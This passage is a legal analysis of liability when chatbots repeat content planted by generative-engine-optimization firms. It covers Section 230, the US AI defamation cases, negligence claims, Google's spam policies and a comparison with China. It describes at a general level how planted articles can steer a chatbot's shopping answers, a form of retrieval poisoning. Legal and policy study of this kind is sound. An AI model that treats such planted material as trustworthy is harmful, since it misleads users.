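A chatbot that answers from retrieved pages falls somewhere between these examples. The best argument for protecting it is that the lie came from the GEO firm and the model only condensed it. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), an appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google over a search result that ran fragments of two court cases together, making a man who had sued over something else appear to be involved in a child indecency case. Google had only shortened and displayed other people's text. Many courts also ask whether a service materially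 contributed to what makes the content unlawful, and a model that repeats an invented battery figure arguably did not.

The argument against protection begins with the definition, under which anyone partly responsible for creating content loses protection for it. A search excerpt consists of someone else's words, but a model composes new sentences. *Can AI Libel You?*, by Volokh and Bambauer, argues that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a 2023 hearing, although his remark was not a ruling.

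A ruling about advertising, *Bouck*, also points in that direction. According to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), the court let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. Katten stresses that the court accepted the plaintiffs' allegations as true and that other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

It makes sense to divide the answer about the Apollo-9 according to where each claim came from. The provider has a reasonable Section 230 defence for claims that the model carried over from the planted articles. Its defence is weak for a drop test that the model invented, and not much stronger for the conclusion that the band suits elderly people if that conclusion appeared in no source. Courts may prefer a simpler rule that treats the whole answer as the provider's own text, particularly if separating the sentences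 proves impractical.

An authoritative ruling could take years. On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in an opinion published by FindLaw that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. According to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), companies that lose an early Section 230 argument must now wait until the case ends to appeal. A chatbot provider might prefer to settle, which would leave the question unresolved.

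### What the defamation cases decided

In the best-known US lawsuits over false AI answers, people and companies say a chatbot damaged their reputation. The five cases below show what a claimant has to prove when an AI system produced the false statement, though none of them began with a GEO campaign.

| Case | False statement | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | A radio host embezzled money | OpenAI won without a trial, May 2025 |
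| Starbuck v. Meta, Delaware | An activist took part in the 2021 Capitol riot | Settled, August 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | The state attorney general sued a solar company | Returned to state court, January 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | The same activist committed sexual assault, among other things | Judge refused to dismiss, July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google, Illinois | An author is serving life in prison | Partly allowed to proceed, September 2026; amended in October |

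Warnings helped OpenAI a great deal in the Walters defamation case. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) describes how a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a court complaint and received a summary that falsely accused Mark Walters of fraud and embezzlement. The ABA Journal reports that the journalist had seen disclaimers about possible errors. The judge held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) adds that Walters failed to show that the journalist believed the output.

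In the Keene case, Google tried to extend this argument to the general public, telling the court that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews conveyed facts, given the disclaimers, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). This is an odd position because Google places the feature above its search results. The argument did not end the case, because the judge found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

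In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge Adams (2026) also declined to rely on Google's warnings at the start of the case, because the complaint did not mention them and she could not tell what they said or who had seen them. She noted that the Georgia court had ruled only after the parties exchanged evidence.

#### Fault and notice

Under the standard from the Supreme Court's 1964 decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Private claimants generally need to show only carelessness. Walters was a public figure and also failed to prove actual malice. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the court rejected the idea that a developer is automatically liable for every hallucination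 its model produces.

Knowledge is hard to show when no employee read the statement before publication. To show it, Starbuck and Keene both rely on complaints they had sent to Google. Starbuck alleges that he alerted the company publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, and that its legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements in his lawsuit came after those letters. They include a rape allegation and a claim of a conviction for a crime that never happened.

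Google objected that the complaint did not reveal what the letters said, and that a notice to lawyers does not show what the people responsible for the AI knew. Adams accepted that Starbuck will eventually have to prove knowledge by those responsible, but thought the legal department might be among them. At this stage Starbuck only needed a possible case under Delaware's standard, which is unusually generous to claimants. Claims Journal (2026) notes that the judge left the novel questions about AI for later.

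Some of his evidence looks weak. Starbuck says Google's AI generated an admission that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had an "engineered bias" against him. Adams would not rule out that the AI had access to such information, but a chatbot that generated a false criminal record could just as easily have generated a false user count. Internal records should settle the matter. *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reports that Google told the court he had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements. His dated letters are much better evidence than the chatbot's output.

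#### Proof of harm

Wolf River Electric has the clearest financial loss. In late 2024 it noticed customers cancelling contracts, and some said a Google search had put them off, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 even after the chief executive explained that the claims were false. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company appears to be a private claimant with tangible losses.

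Wolf River's total losses are harder to assess. The company first claimed $24.7 million for 2024 and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. Evidence that a named customer cancelled because of a particular statement is more convincing than either figure. No court has yet decided whether Google was at fault. The case went back to state court only because Google tried to move it to federal court 87 days after learning how much was at stake, well past the 30-day limit.

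In Starbuck's case, Adams held that emotional distress was enough for the claim to continue, even without a precise account of how his reputation was damaged. A disappointed wristband buyer could not easily use that reasoning, because the chatbot did not accuse her of anything.

### Why bad shopping advice is different

As in Germany, an answer that only praises the Apollo-9 does not defame anyone, including a rival the chatbot leaves out. If the planted articles contain a claim that the rival's bands catch fire, the rival may sue for defamation or for a related wrong called trade libel, which usually requires proof of specific financial loss.

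The woman would need another claim against the provider, probably negligence or negligent misrepresentation. Courts are cautious about both when the only loss is money and the defendant gave general information to the public. They have been cautious even when someone was seriously injured. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's information as a defective product or to require the publisher to check it.

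A chatbot differs from a book because it answers one person's question and selects sources for that answer. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide proceed, but only to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbot expressed. Someone who ignored chest pain because of the Apollo-9's imaginary readings could try to argue that weak source screening is a design defect. Testing that argument in court would cost too much to be worthwhile for a 90 dollar loss.

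She has a stronger case if the manufacturer paid the provider for the recommendation. The provider would then be involved in advertising, and hiding the payment could be deceptive under Section 5. FTC staff told search companies in 2002, and again in 2013, to distinguish paid results from ordinary ones. Section 230 would not excuse the provider's own failure to disclose the payment.

### Google's private rules

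US law requires little of providers in advance, so much of the daily work against manipulation depends on companies' own rules. On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies cover AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), the update applied existing rules rather than adding new ones. The old definition of spam, which Search Engine Land prints beside the new one, mentioned only deceiving users and manipulating rankings. The new one also mentions "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search".

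Several of Google's detailed policies closely describe GEO work. Google prohibits hidden text and producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, "no matter how it's created". The ban therefore applies equally to fifty reviews by hired writers and fifty by a chatbot, whereas China's AI measures depend on that distinction. The policies also ban using automated queries to check rankings without permission, so a GEO firm can break them just by measuring its results with a script.

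Google's spam rules have gaps that would help the wristband insider. One policy covers third-party articles placed on an established site to benefit from its reputation, but it exempts press release services and sites designed for users' own posts. His articles were on self-publishing accounts. Google could still treat them as spam under the general definition, but 11 articles are few for a system designed to detect mass production.

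A site that breaks Google's rules may rank lower or disappear from its search results. For an established brand, that could cost more than a fine, but a GEO firm using disposable accounts loses very little. Buyers get no money back, and the policies don't bind other companies' chatbots, such as ChatGPT.

Google has wide freedom in applying its spam policies. In *e-ventures Worldwide v. Google* (2017), a federal court in Florida held that the First Amendment protected Google's decision to remove a search optimization company's websites as spam. An honest manufacturer that Google mistakes for a spammer therefore has few legal options beyond asking Google to reconsider.

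### Compared with China

Before anyone complains, a Chinese provider has to file its algorithm, pass a safety assessment, screen its training data and try to improve accuracy. US federal law imposes no comparable set of duties on the provider of an ordinary shopping chatbot. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to mark generated images, video and audio, but not text. A US provider can ignore GEO manipulation without breaking a filing or accuracy rule, although it risks losing users.

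Once a lawsuit gets past its early stages, the US claimant has the advantage of discovery, which lets each side demand the other's internal documents and question its employees under oath. Starbuck may learn who at Google read his letters, while a Chinese consumer has no equivalent right to see how a chatbot ranked its sources. But discovery is expensive and most useful to people with claims worth millions. Chinese law gives a defamed person a quicker remedy, because a provider that ignores a proper notice becomes liable for the resulting harm, whereas in the US a notice is mainly evidence about fault.

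The agencies also have different powers. A Chinese market regulator can send inspectors to a GEO firm and then fine it, as happened in Beijing. The FTC can demand documents, but only a court can impose the civil penalties for fake reviews. During a campaign, the CAC can press chatbot companies to cross-check their sources. A US agency that told providers which sources to prefer would face a First Amendment challenge, probably a strong one.

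Chinese and US law are most similar in how they treat marketers. Both prohibit invented reviews, can hold the client liable as well as the firm it hires, and let competitors sue. The reported Chinese fines of 50,000 yuan, roughly 7,000 dollars, are far below the US maximum for a single fake testimonial. But the US penalty deters a GEO firm only if the FTC is willing to take a small company to court, whereas a Chinese district office can impose a fine without a judge.
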